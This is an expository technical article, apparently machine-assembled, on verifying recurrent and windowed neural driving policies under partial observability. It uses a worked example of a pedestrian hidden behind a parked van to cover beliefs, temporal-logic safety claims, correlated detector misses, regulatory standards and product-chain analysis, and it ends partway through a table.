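# Verifying recurrent driving policies under partial observability

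## Driving with an incomplete view: road states, beliefs and network memory

A driving policy is the part of an automated car that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. In many current systems it is a neural network. No single sensor reading contains everything that matters for the next action. For example, a parked van hides whatever is behind it, and one camera image does not show how fast anything is moving. The policy therefore has to use earlier readings too, and a recurrent policy does this by carrying an internal vector, its memory, from one moment to the next. Verifying such a policy means establishing, by proof, computation or testing, that a car under its control meets a stated safety requirement. This is hard because the requirement is about the road, but the policy acts on its memory of the road, which can differ from the road's actual state.

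The standard model of the problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent acts on incomplete or noisy observations of the world's state. Karl Johan Åström set out the general framework for processes with discrete states in 1965. In 1973 Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed how to compute optimal policies over a finite number of steps. Operations researchers developed the theory and named it, and Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra helped bring it into artificial intelligence with a 1998 paper. Engineers have since applied it to robot navigation, machine maintenance and aircraft collision avoidance.

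### The parts of the model

A POMDP runs in discrete ticks. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give a common definition with eight parts. In terms of driving they are:

- a set $S$ of road states, where a road state is the true situation outside and inside the car, including what no sensor shows;
- a set $A$ of actions, such as braking gently or holding speed;
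- a set $\Omega$ of observations, which may be raw images or the output of a detector;
- starting probabilities $p_0(s)$ for the road states;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that road state $s'$ follows $s$ when the car takes action $a$;
- an observation model $O(o \mid s)$, the chance of observation $o$ in road state $s$;
- a reward $R(s, a, s')$ for each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

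The Markov assumption is that, given the present road state and action, the past adds nothing to the forecast of the next road state. Modellers can often make this true by putting more into the state. If pedestrians who have hesitated once tend to hesitate again, the road state must include whether a pedestrian has hesitated. The observation model similarly assumes that errors at different ticks are independent given the road states. Dirt on a lens violates this assumption because it hides the same pedestrian tick after tick, unless the road state also includes the condition of the lens. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses a slightly more general model, with one joint probability for the next state and the next observation.

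The history at tick $t$ is the sequence of observations and actions so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. It contains all the evidence that a policy could gather up to that point in the drive. It also keeps growing, since a camera running at 20 frames per second adds 72,000 images an hour.

### Computing the belief

The belief condenses the history into a probability distribution over road states, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. It has a recursive formula. Suppose the belief at one tick is $b$, the car takes action $a$, and observation $o'$ arrives. Before using $o'$, the transition probabilities already shift the belief:

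$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Bayes' rule then brings in the observation:

$$P(s' \mid h, a, o') = \frac{P(o' \mid s', h, a)\; P(s' \mid h, a)}{P(o' \mid h, a)}.$$

The second factor in the numerator is the predicted belief $\bar b(s')$. In the first factor the history and the action drop out, because the observation model makes the reading depend on the road state alone, which leaves $O(o' \mid s')$. The denominator is the numerator summed over all road states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result is the belief update:

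$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\, \bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'')\, \bar b(s'')}.$$

At the first tick there is no earlier belief to carry forward, and $p_0$ takes the place of $\bar b$.

Lambrechts and colleagues abbreviate the whole calculation as $b' = f(b; a, o')$. Every number inside $f$ comes from $T$ and $O$. If those are wrong, the belief is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The only sign of this is the denominator, which is the model's probability for the observation that arrived. A long run of very low probabilities is a reason to distrust the model.

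The belief support is the set of road states to which the belief assigns a probability above zero. It is much coarser than the belief. Updating it requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

Exact updating works for small sets of road states. With continuous positions and speeds, integrals replace the sums and the calculation usually becomes intractable. In that case, Lambrechts and colleagues use a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled states. Sinha and Mahajan point out that even a particle filter is computationally demanding for the embedded computers in robots.

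### A pedestrian behind a parked van

A car approaches a van parked at the kerb. In one road state, a pedestrian is standing behind the van; in the other, nobody is. Before any reading, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.1. At each of three ticks, the car's detector returns either a glimpse, such as a foot below the bumper, or a blank. The probability of a glimpse is 0.6 if a pedestrian is there and 0.05 if nobody is, because a shadow or reflection can also produce one. The readings are independent given the road state. The road state stays the same for all three ticks, so only the observation step changes the belief, not the prediction step. All these numbers are illustrative.

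Suppose the first reading is a glimpse. The weight for "pedestrian" is $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ and the weight for "nobody" is $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives the belief in a pedestrian, $0.06 / 0.105 = 0.57$. The beliefs for other sequences of readings follow in the same way.

| Readings so far | Weight for "pedestrian" | Weight for "nobody" | Belief in a pedestrian |
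|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| glimpse | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.57 |
| blank | 0.04 | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| blank, blank, blank | 0.0064 | 0.7716 | 0.008 |
| glimpse, blank, blank | 0.0096 | 0.0406 | 0.19 |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, which start at 1 to 9 for a pedestrian. Each glimpse multiplies them by $0.6/0.05 = 12$, and each blank multiplies them by $0.4/0.95 \approx 0.42$. Three blanks slightly more than cancel one glimpse. The bottom row has one glimpse and only two blanks, so the belief ends at about twice its starting value. The belief support contains both road states throughout, because no reading rules either out.

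The two longest sequences end with the same reading, so a policy that uses only the latest reading must treat them the same way. Yet a pedestrian is 23 times as likely after one sequence as after the other.

The belief after three blanks depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a lasting feature of the scene determined the detector's first result, and the detector repeated that result at every later tick, the second and third blanks would add no information. The belief would then stay at 0.045, more than five times the value in the table.

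### Why an optimal policy needs only the belief

An action's expected reward is an average over road states weighted by the belief $b$ that results from the history, so the history affects it only through $b$. The same is true of the probability of each next observation $o'$, and the next belief after action $a$ is $f(b; a, o')$. Two histories with the same belief therefore give the car the same expected reward for each action and the same chances of every later belief. Working backwards from the last tick shows that the best achievable value and the best action at each tick depend on the history only through $b$. With discounting, the argument also applies to a run without a last tick.

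In the van example, the resulting rule can be a single threshold on the belief $b$ that a pedestrian is there. Suppose slowing down incurs a loss of $c$, and driving on incurs an average loss of $L$ if a pedestrian is there and no loss otherwise. Slowing is better when $bL > c$, or $b > c/L$. With an illustrative threshold of 0.05, the car slows after a glimpse followed by two blanks, but drives on after a third blank.

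Unlike the full theory, this one-step rule doesn't account for actions that help the car see better, such as moving a little away from the van to open up the line of sight. Such a move takes some time but yields a sharper belief at the next tick, and an optimal policy weighs the delay against the sharper belief.

"Optimal" here means having the highest expected reward, which does not guarantee safety. If the reward penalizes delay heavily, the optimal policy takes risks.

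### Network memory as a learned summary

A belief tracker needs $T$ and $O$. Developers who train a policy on driving video rarely have either in explicit form, and a recurrent policy does without them. It consists of two functions whose weights $\theta$ come from training:

$$m_t = u_\theta(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_\theta(m_t).$$

The memory update $u_\theta$ computes the new network memory from the old memory, the last action and the new observation. The action rule $\pi_\theta$ then selects an action based on the new memory. Machine-learning papers call $m_t$ the hidden state, which is confusing here because the road state is what the car cannot see. Two common designs for $u_\theta$ are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each memory component is kept at each tick.

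The belief update, $b_t = f(b_{t-1}; a_{t-1}, o_t)$, has the same form as the memory update, which is why Lambrechts and colleagues set the two equations side by side. Both turn a growing history into an object of fixed size, one tick at a time. Anyone who has $T$ and $O$ can derive $f$, and can read one entry of $b$ as the probability that a pedestrian is behind the van. The memory update is instead learned by adjusting weights until the network's outputs fit a training signal. No component of $m_t$ has an assigned meaning, and there is no stated model from which to recompute it.

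A network's memory can nevertheless match the belief exactly. Suppose a one-unit recurrent network stores a number that starts at $\ln(1/9) = -2.197$, rises by $\ln 12 = 2.485$ at each glimpse and falls by 0.865 at each blank. This number is the logarithm of the odds. After a glimpse and two blanks it is $-1.442$, a probability of 0.19. Training might produce these weights, but it might just as easily produce weights under which the effect of a glimpse fades within a tick or two, particularly if the training drives contained few cases where an old glimpse mattered.

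Sinha and Mahajan call all such summaries agent states. An agent state is any quantity that a fixed rule updates from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation. The belief is one example, and the current node of a finite-state controller is another. A finite-state controller is a policy with a finite number of memory nodes and explicit rules for acting and for moving between nodes. A window of the last few observations and actions is also an agent state, because a fixed rule updates it at each tick by dropping the oldest entry and adding the newest.

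The window case extends the theory to many transformer policies. A transformer processes a whole sequence at once instead of carrying a vector forward. If that sequence is always the last $n$ frames, those frames are the policy's memory, and an analysis can use the window in place of $m_t$.

Keeping only a window of recent readings usually loses useful information. An agent state is enough for optimal action if it is an information state, meaning that it predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. The belief is always an information state, and Sinha and Mahajan give the window as a simple example of a summary that may not be one. Suppose the car at the van keeps only the last two readings. The window then holds the same two blanks after "glimpse, blank, blank" as after "blank, blank, blank". The probability of a pedestrian given those two blanks alone is 0.019,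 which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the car drives on in both cases, even though the full history with the glimpse gives a probability of 0.19. Sinha and Mahajan also show by example that random choice can improve a policy whose memory has lost information, although it never improves a policy with the full history, so some randomness in a driving policy is not in itself a sign of a defect.

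A window makes the verifier's task easier because an observation older than the window cannot influence the action through the network, so the network's inputs are sequences of one known length. A recurrent memory generally has no such limit. A reading from several minutes ago may still affect the action, and an argument about the policy has to cover drives of any duration.

### What memory driving systems actually have

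Some published policies have no memory. The policy in *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021), for example, maps the current sensor input straight to an action. Its training used driving logs with the position and speed of every road user, which is close to having the road state, but the finished policy drives from the sensors alone. In the van example, such a policy would have no record of the glimpse at the next tick.

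*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) compares driving policies with and without temporal information. A policy that used features learned over time improved on a single-frame policy by 33% in steering and 46% in speed. A version that learned only from control errors, without also learning to predict the future scene, achieved well under half of that gain. This fits the theory, in which a good summary of past observations predicts future ones. However, these are average control scores, which can improve a good deal without any change in how a policy handles the rare case of a pedestrian behind a van.

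The best-documented case of recurrent memory in a product is openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. It is a Level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, tested it on the road and rebuilt its network. The original network reduced two consecutive camera frames to a list of features and passed these to a GRU. Further layers then computed five candidate trajectories, with a confidence for each. In the rebuilt version, the GRU's memory had 512 components. The network structure was open, but comma.ai kept its training process and most of its data internal, so outsiders could see the form of the memory update but could not reproduce the training that produced its weights.

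comma.ai later dropped the GRU. Its release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0* announce a fixed-length history in its place, on the grounds that GRUs tend to learn a compressed representation over time, which "causes lag and general slowness of reaction to sudden changes". The notes describe the new model as quicker to react and less prone to "cheating", comma.ai's word for exploiting artefacts of the training simulator, but they give no measurements. The lag is also not inherent in recurrence. The one-unit network at the van jumps from 0.10 to 0.57 at the first glimpse, with no delay. What comma.ai describes is a tendency of GRUs under its own training, and that is as much a reason to examine each trained network separately as a reason to prefer windows.

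In the same release, the developers added noise to the features during training, which limited each frame to about 700 bits of information. Under that limit, the features preserve a faint glimpse behind a van only if training made it worth encoding.

Later versions of openpilot kept the window. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) defines the policy on the history of observations and actions, as the theory does, but its transformer reads only the features of the last two seconds. In *openpilot 0.10.3*, comma.ai changed the attention layer to accept histories of varying length, but noted that this did not alter the behaviour of its current training. The policy in *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, is a small transformer with a context of ten frames, which covers two seconds at five frames per second. At 50 km/h a car travels 28 metres in that time. If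 the camera captured a pedestrian only for an instant, 40 metres back, the window holds no trace of them unless the car slowed down in response, in which case its present speed still carries some of that information.

Other recent systems also use windows. The fully open policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) receives the current front-camera frame, one frame from a second earlier and the car's own speed. Even this short memory creates a known hazard. Most driving is uneventful, so the current speed predicts the next speed very well, and a policy that learns to extrapolate it brakes too late when the car ahead slows. KE:SAI withholds the speed in the first stage of training so that the network learns to interpret the images before it can rely on speed.

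NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and according to *Training Cars to Reason*, its input is the video and trajectory from the last two seconds. A newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, appeared in August 2026. A Japanese summit report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), describes an NVIDIA design in which a conventional driving stack runs beside the reasoning model and a further layer chooses between their trajectories. In that design, any one network's memory is only part of the car's memory. At the same summit, the Japanese developer Turing presented an approach to situations like the one at the van. Its model includes logic for inferring what might be in the cameras' blind spots, and the difficult cases it named include pedestrians stepping out of narrow streets.

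Researchers still study recurrent driving networks. The best known are probably liquid networks and neural circuit policies, which are small networks that are recurrent by design and whose units follow differential equations over time.

The type of memory is harder to establish for the large commercial fleets. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a few large models with camera, lidar and radar input, detailed maps that serve as a kind of long-term memory, and a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This architecture could use a recurrent vector, a window or a mixture of the two. A verifier should treat the question as open for both Waymo and the British developer Wayve, and ask the companies directly.

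The answer has to cover more than the driving network. openpilot, for example, continually re-estimates how the camera sits in the car while driving, as Chen and colleagues describe. Its 0.9.0 release added a program that learns how each car responds to steering torque and saves the values at the end of a trip for the next one. Two cars with the same software and the same last two seconds of video can therefore apply different torque to the steering.

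## Stating the safety claim and the model it depends on

"The car drives safely" is too vague to prove or refute. A checkable claim must specify a property (an event that must or must not happen), a limit on the probability of violating it, a time horizon, a set of starting conditions and an operating domain (the range of roads, weather and traffic it covers). For the car approaching the parked van, the claim could be that the probability of a collision is at most 0.01 per crossing, where a crossing is one drive past the van, from the first detector reading until the van is behind the car. The starting condition is a probability of 0.1 that a pedestrian is standing behind the van, and the domain could be dry city streets in daylight at up to 30 km/h.

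Suppose a controller takes three readings and drives on only if all three are blank. After any glimpse, it stops and waits for a remote operator, so the crossing ends without a collision. We pessimistically assume that a pedestrian behind the van always steps out in front of a car that drives on. A collision then requires a pedestrian and three misses in a row, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.4^3 = 0.0064$, so the claim holds.

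Small changes to the parts of the claim would make it false. With the same controller, the collision risk exceeds the limit of 0.01 once the starting probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.156. Outside a school at closing time, that probability might be 0.3, which gives a risk of 0.019 per crossing, but a fleet that rarely passes schools could still meet the limit on average. The claim therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to every kind of street or to the average over all of them. The horizon matters just as much, because a risk of 0.0064 per van adds up to a 12% chance of at least one collision over twenty such vans.

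The figure of 0.0064 is a share of all crossings, so it also differs from the belief after three blanks (0.008), which is a share of the 78% of crossings in which the car drives on.

### Driving properties in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for properties of whole runs of a system. In linear temporal logic, a formula is true or false of one run, which is a sequence of situations tick after tick. $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every tick from now on, and $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later tick. A bound can limit the wait, so $\mathbf{F}^{\le 2}\,\varphi$ means "within two ticks". Three properties of the car at the van are:

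- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$: the car never collides.
- $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{glimpse} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}^{\le 2}\,\text{slow})$: whenever the detector returns a glimpse, the car is moving slowly within two ticks.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\text{past}$: the car eventually gets past the van.

The first is a safety property, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes as "bad things never happen". The last is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. A specification needs both kinds, because a car that never moves satisfies the first two formulas.

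The second formula uses only readings and speeds, so a verifier can check it on the car's log without knowing what was behind the van. Replacing "glimpse" with "pedestrian" would make the formula refer to the road state. No policy that ever passes a van at speed could guarantee that version, because a pedestrian sometimes produces only blank readings. It helps to check whether each term in a driving policy's specification refers to the road state or to the log.

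Writing the rules down can also expose conflicts between them before anyone examines a network. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where driving handbooks advise a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road with such a line, no car can obey both rules and also satisfy $\mathbf{F}\,\text{past}$. The engineers have to decide which rule the car may break, because more training data cannot resolve the conflict.

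For a plain formula, verification ends either with a proof that every run satisfies it or with a counterexample, a run that breaks it. At the van a counterexample always exists, namely a pedestrian and three blanks, so the claim has to limit how probable such runs are. Probabilistic temporal logic writes the limit as

$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\,\mathbf{F}^{\le N}\,\text{collision}\,],$$

where $N$ is a number of ticks long enough for one crossing. The formula holds if runs with a collision in the first $N$ ticks have a total probability of at most 0.01, given the starting conditions. Model checking can compute this probability for a finite-state controller on a stated model.

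### Choosing an observation model

Provable guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out. The calculation of 0.0064 uses the starting probability once and the detector's miss rate three times, so the result is most sensitive to the observation model. Verifiers can build an observation model in several ways.

The most direct way to specify the observation model is to measure fixed error rates. A test team collects approaches in which it knows whether a pedestrian was there, counts glimpses and blanks, and enters the frequencies in $O(o \mid s)$. This gives definite probabilities that any method of computing a belief can use. The hard part is finding out the true road state. If the labels come from ordinary driving video, the pedestrians in the data are mostly those who later walked into view. Those who stayed hidden are counted as absent,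 so the measured miss rate is probably too low. A single average also hides how the error rates vary with rain, distance and the height of the van.

A more cautious modeller replaces each rate with a range. If the miss rate is between 0.3 and 0.5, the worst case for the three-blank controller is $0.1 \times 0.5^3 = 0.0125$, and the claim fails. The claim holds only if the miss rate is known to be below 0.464. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues rank these "uncertain" POMDPs as the most expressive in a sequence of models, because they represent limited knowledge of the probabilities themselves.

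The extreme version of the model drops probabilities and lists only which readings are possible in each road state. A verifier can then compute only the belief support, which is the set of road states consistent with the readings so far. At the parked van, this set always includes a state with a hidden pedestrian, so a controller is acceptable only if it passes slowly enough to stop if somebody appears. This guarantee rests on few assumptions, but it requires the car to drive slowly past every parked van.

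A perception contract is a bound on perception error together with the conditions under which it applies. For example, the bound might be that in daylight and within 30 metres, the detector places any visible pedestrian within half a metre of the true position. One team can then verify the controller on the assumption that the contract holds, while another tests whether the detector's errors stay within it. Reachability analysis under bounded estimation error starts from such a bound. The contract in this example covers only visible pedestrians, so it is useless at the van. A better contract for the van would cover the whole sequence of readings, with a probability of at most 0.1 that three in a row are blank if a pedestrian is there. The collision probability is then at most $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, however the three readings depend on one another. This leaves the perception team to show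 that the 0.1 bound holds throughout the operating domain.

In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) put a trained network into the model instead of a table of its error rates. Their "neuro-symbolic" POMDP has continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and discrete observations and actions. The network classifies its input into a symbol, which could be "glimpse" or "blank", and the agent chooses its actions based on these symbols. A prototype computed approximately optimal strategies for dynamic car parking and for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Both networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A classifier built from these units divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries and assigns one symbol to each, so an algorithm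 can calculate with regions instead of individual points.

This approach helps with the van problem because the network's mistakes follow from the state. If neither the car nor the scene changes, the network makes the same mistake three times, and the model treats it as one mistake. But the model must then include everything that affects the network's input. For a camera, it must describe how a road state becomes an image, and the result doesn't cover any glare or dirt that the description omits.

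Yan and colleagues also solve a different problem. They synthesize a strategy that decides symbolically, whereas a verifier starts with an already trained recurrent policy. They also optimize discounted reward, so with a discount factor of 0.95, a collision at tick 40 has only 13% of the weight of an immediate one. An expected discounted loss of 0.0013 could therefore mean a collision probability of 0.01.

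Other road users' reactions to the car belong in the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which depend on the car's action, rather than in the observation model. For example, a pedestrian may cross because the car slows down, or stay put on hearing it speed up. But driving logs record how people reacted to whoever was driving at the time, and people may react differently to a new policy. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) extends the neural-perception model to games, in which other agents choose their own actions. If the opponent in the game acts to maximize the probability of a collision, a bound on that probability holds for every reaction the game allows. The bound may be far too pessimistic, because most pedestrians try to avoid collisions.

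### When the same obstruction blanks every tick

The calculation of 0.0064 multiplies three miss rates together, which is correct only if the misses are independent given the road state. This is doubtful at a parked van, because a bumper low enough to hide a pedestrian's feet at the first tick will probably hide them at the second and third as well. In the extreme case, the first result determines the other two. A pedestrian then produces three blanks with probability 0.4, and the collision probability is $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, four times the limit.

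Less extreme cases can also break the claim. Suppose the first result persists in a fraction $\rho$ of crossings and the ticks are independent in the rest. The collision probability is

$$0.1\,\bigl[\rho \cdot 0.4 + (1-\rho)\cdot 0.4^3\bigr] = 0.0064 + 0.0336\,\rho,$$

which passes 0.01 when $\rho$ is about 0.107. Nor does the failure need a lasting obstruction in the usual sense. If half of all vans are tall, with a miss rate of 0.2, and half are low, with a miss rate of 0.6, the ticks can be perfectly independent at each van and the claim still fails.

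| How misses occur when a pedestrian is there | Probability of three blanks | Collision probability per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| independently, at a rate of 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.0064 |
| first result persists in 11% of crossings | 0.101 | 0.0101 |
| rate of 0.2 at half the vans, 0.6 at the others | 0.112 | 0.0112 |
| first result always persists | 0.400 | 0.0400 |

In every row, the detector misses a pedestrian at 40% of ticks, so a test report that gives only this rate would be the same for all the rows.

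A belief tracker that assumes independence makes the same error. It gives 0.8% after three blanks, but the correct figure is 4.5% if the first result always persists. The usual warning sign, a run of readings that is improbable under the model, doesn't appear, because the model predicts three blanks in 78% of crossings and they actually occur in about 90%.

The independence assumption also appears in research on training. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help*, Haklidir (2026) trained highway-driving policies in a simulator that hid each neighbouring vehicle independently at every step, with a probability of 10%, 25% or 50% depending on the difficulty level. Even at 50%, a vehicle has less than a 0.1% chance of staying hidden for ten steps in a row, whereas a lorry in the next lane can hide a car for much longer. Haklidir notes this limitation and leaves persistent occlusion to future work.

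In the same experiments, Haklidir measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next observation. The disagreement stayed low under the heaviest occlusion, because the simulator recorded a hidden vehicle as zeros and the networks could make matching predictions of the visible scene without detecting the vehicle. A test for correlated errors therefore needs the true road state and cannot rely only on agreement among predictions of the sensor readings.

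The simplest such test is to stage approaches to parked vans with a dummy pedestrian behind them and count how often all three readings are blank. At a miss rate of 0.4, this should happen in about 13 of 200 approaches if misses are independent and about 80 if they are fully persistent. The claim fails if the long-run frequency is above 10%, or 20 in 200. Chance alone moves the count by three or four either way, so 200 approaches would reveal full persistence but could easily miss the 11% case.

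If the miss rate is not known in advance, the team can test for correlated errors by shuffling the readings. It reassigns the first-tick readings at random among the approaches, then does the same separately for the second and third ticks. This preserves the miss rate at each tick but removes any connection between ticks. If the real data contain clearly more triple blanks than almost all the shuffled versions, the errors are correlated.

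Counting triple blanks is better than looking only at neighbouring pairs. In the 11% case, the chance that a blank follows a blank rises only from 0.40 to 0.47, while triple blanks become more than 50% more frequent. The approaches must also vary in the ways that real streets do, because 200 runs past the same van with the dummy in the same place test only one obstruction.

Once the test has found a correlation, the team can look for its cause by repeating the comparison within groups, such as tall vans and low vans. If the dependence disappears within each group, the van's height belongs in the road state, and the belief update will then handle it correctly. If no measured feature explains the dependence, the verifier can instead use a contract for the whole sequence, which needs no assumption of independence. It may also help to change the controller so that it takes readings from clearly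 different angles, since these are less likely to share an obstruction than three readings in quick succession.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The main standards and rules for automated driving call for a safety case, and mostly let the manufacturer choose the evidence for it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. UL 4600 is built around such a case, and its latest edition, the third, dates from March 2023. According to the scope in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard assumes operation without human supervision, so it does not fit a supervised system such as openpilot.

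ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is an argument framework with guidance that addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A typical example is a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian. The second edition was still a working draft in July 2026. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard for hardware and software faults, are insufficient for the higher levels of automation, and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 fill the gap.

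ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends the approach to AI components. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of "absence of unreasonable risk", but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it.

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, in two instruments. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 leaves each participating country to decide how far to bring the rules into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185, on vehicle approval, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties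 object.

Both instruments rest on audited safety management, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft global regulation, found general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance limits or mandatory technology. A manufacturer therefore has to choose and defend its own numerical limit, such as "at most 0.01 per crossing".

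The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, but allows other measures if the manufacturer can justify them. Suppose a car passes ten such vans an hour and one collision in ten is fatal. Even if vans are the only danger on the road, meeting the limit requires a collision probability of at most $10^{-7}$ per crossing, which is 100,000 times stricter than the illustrative limit of 0.01. A controller could achieve this by waiting for 16 blanks if ticks are independent, but no number of blanks would be enough if an obstruction always persists.

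The 2022 text also contains a rule that fits the van example almost exactly. When an obstructed pedestrian crosses in front of the car, the system must reduce the car's speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. This rule concerns the severity of a collision, so a policy could comply with it and still violate the safety claim. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

Judging by their scopes and official summaries, none of these documents requires formal verification. The European Commission bases its assessment on traffic scenarios, an audit of the safety concept and the manufacturer's management system, physical tests, checks on the credibility of simulations, and in-service reports. A team that claims conformity with the ISO or UL standards should still check their individual clauses. A formal proof can serve as evidence in a safety case, and an assessor could then reasonably ask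 how the team tested its observation model.

The UN rules may become more specific about neural driving policies. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. According to a summary by the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper lists three concerns about these systems: limited visibility into their decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Japan wants the UN working group to settle the issues and any special requirements for such systems before amending the text of the rules.

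## Analysing road, car and network memory as one system

The collision probability of 0.0064 at the van came from a controller simple enough to analyse by hand. A trained recurrent policy is far more complicated, and its memory may be a poor estimate of what is on the road, but an exact analysis is still possible in principle. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the road state and the network memory together form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The collision probability is a property of this chain, whether or not the memory resembles a belief.

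### The product chain

Suppose the road state is $s$ and the network memory is $m$. One tick then consists of four steps:

- The policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid m)$. For a policy without randomness, this is 1 for one action and 0 for the rest.
- The road state changes to $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$.
- The sensors return reading $o'$ with probability $O(o' \mid s')$.
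- The network computes its new memory, $m' = u(m, a, o')$.

None of these steps uses anything older than $s$ and $m$, so the pair $(s, m)$ has the Markov property. Multiplying the probabilities and summing over all actions and readings gives the transition formula:

$$P(s', m' \mid s, m) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid m)\, T(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{o'} O(o' \mid s')\, \mathbf{1}[m' = u(m, a, o')].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the update turns $m$ into $m'$ and 0 otherwise, so the inner sum is the total probability of all readings that lead to $m'$. Sinha and Mahajan call the pair the product process and derive the same formula from their joint probability for the next state and observation. They also allow the memory update to be random, in which case a probability replaces the indicator.

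The formula holds only if $m$ contains everything the car's software carries from one tick to the next, which in openpilot includes the learned steering response. Similarly, $s$ must contain any lasting condition that affects the readings.

The verifier needs $T$ and $O$ to write down this chain, but the car doesn't need them to drive. The computed collision probability may be wrong if the verifier's $T$ or $O$ is wrong, but it is still correct when the car's memory is wrong about the road, because the chain includes the mistaken memory and the actions that follow from it.

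The analysis has to include the road state, even though a team can log the memory vector on every drive but often can't find out what was behind the van, because the memory alone is generally not Markov. Suppose the car's memory holds only its latest reading. The memory is the same after "glimpse, blank" as after "blank, blank", but the probability that the next reading is a glimpse is 0.25 after the first and 0.06 after the second, because the earlier glimpse makes a pedestrian more likely. Sinha and Mahajan state the general rule that a memory that is not an information state may lack the Markov property. A team that sorts logged memory vectors into clusters and counts the moves between them can therefore get wrong probabilities for anything longer than one tick. The resulting chain also can't represent a collision, because a collision is an event on the road and the chain contains only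 memory states.

### Three controllers at the van

Three controllers each have a memory with two nodes, "clear" and "alert". The memory starts at "clear", and any glimpse sets it to "alert". After three readings, the car drives on if the memory is at "clear" and stops otherwise. As before, a pedestrian behind the van always steps out in front of a car that drives on.

The controllers differ only in $q$, the probability that a blank resets the memory from "alert" to "clear". With $q = 1$, the memory always matches the latest reading, so the decision depends only on the last tick. With $q = 0$, the memory is a latch, and a single glimpse sets it to "alert" for the rest of the crossing. With $q = 0.2$, it is a leaky latch, a crude model of a recurrent network in which the effect of a glimpse fades.

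The product chain has four states, one for each combination of the two road states and the two nodes. If a pedestrian is there, the leaky latch stays at "clear" with probability 0.4 and returns from "alert" to "clear" with probability $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. If nobody is there, these probabilities are 0.95 and $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$. Applying these probabilities at each tick gives the following results for the leaky latch.

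| After tick | Pedestrian, clear | Pedestrian, alert | Nobody, clear | Nobody, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.9000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0600 | 0.8550 | 0.0450 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0792 | 0.8208 | 0.0792 |
| 3 | 0.0147 | 0.0853 | 0.7948 | 0.1052 |

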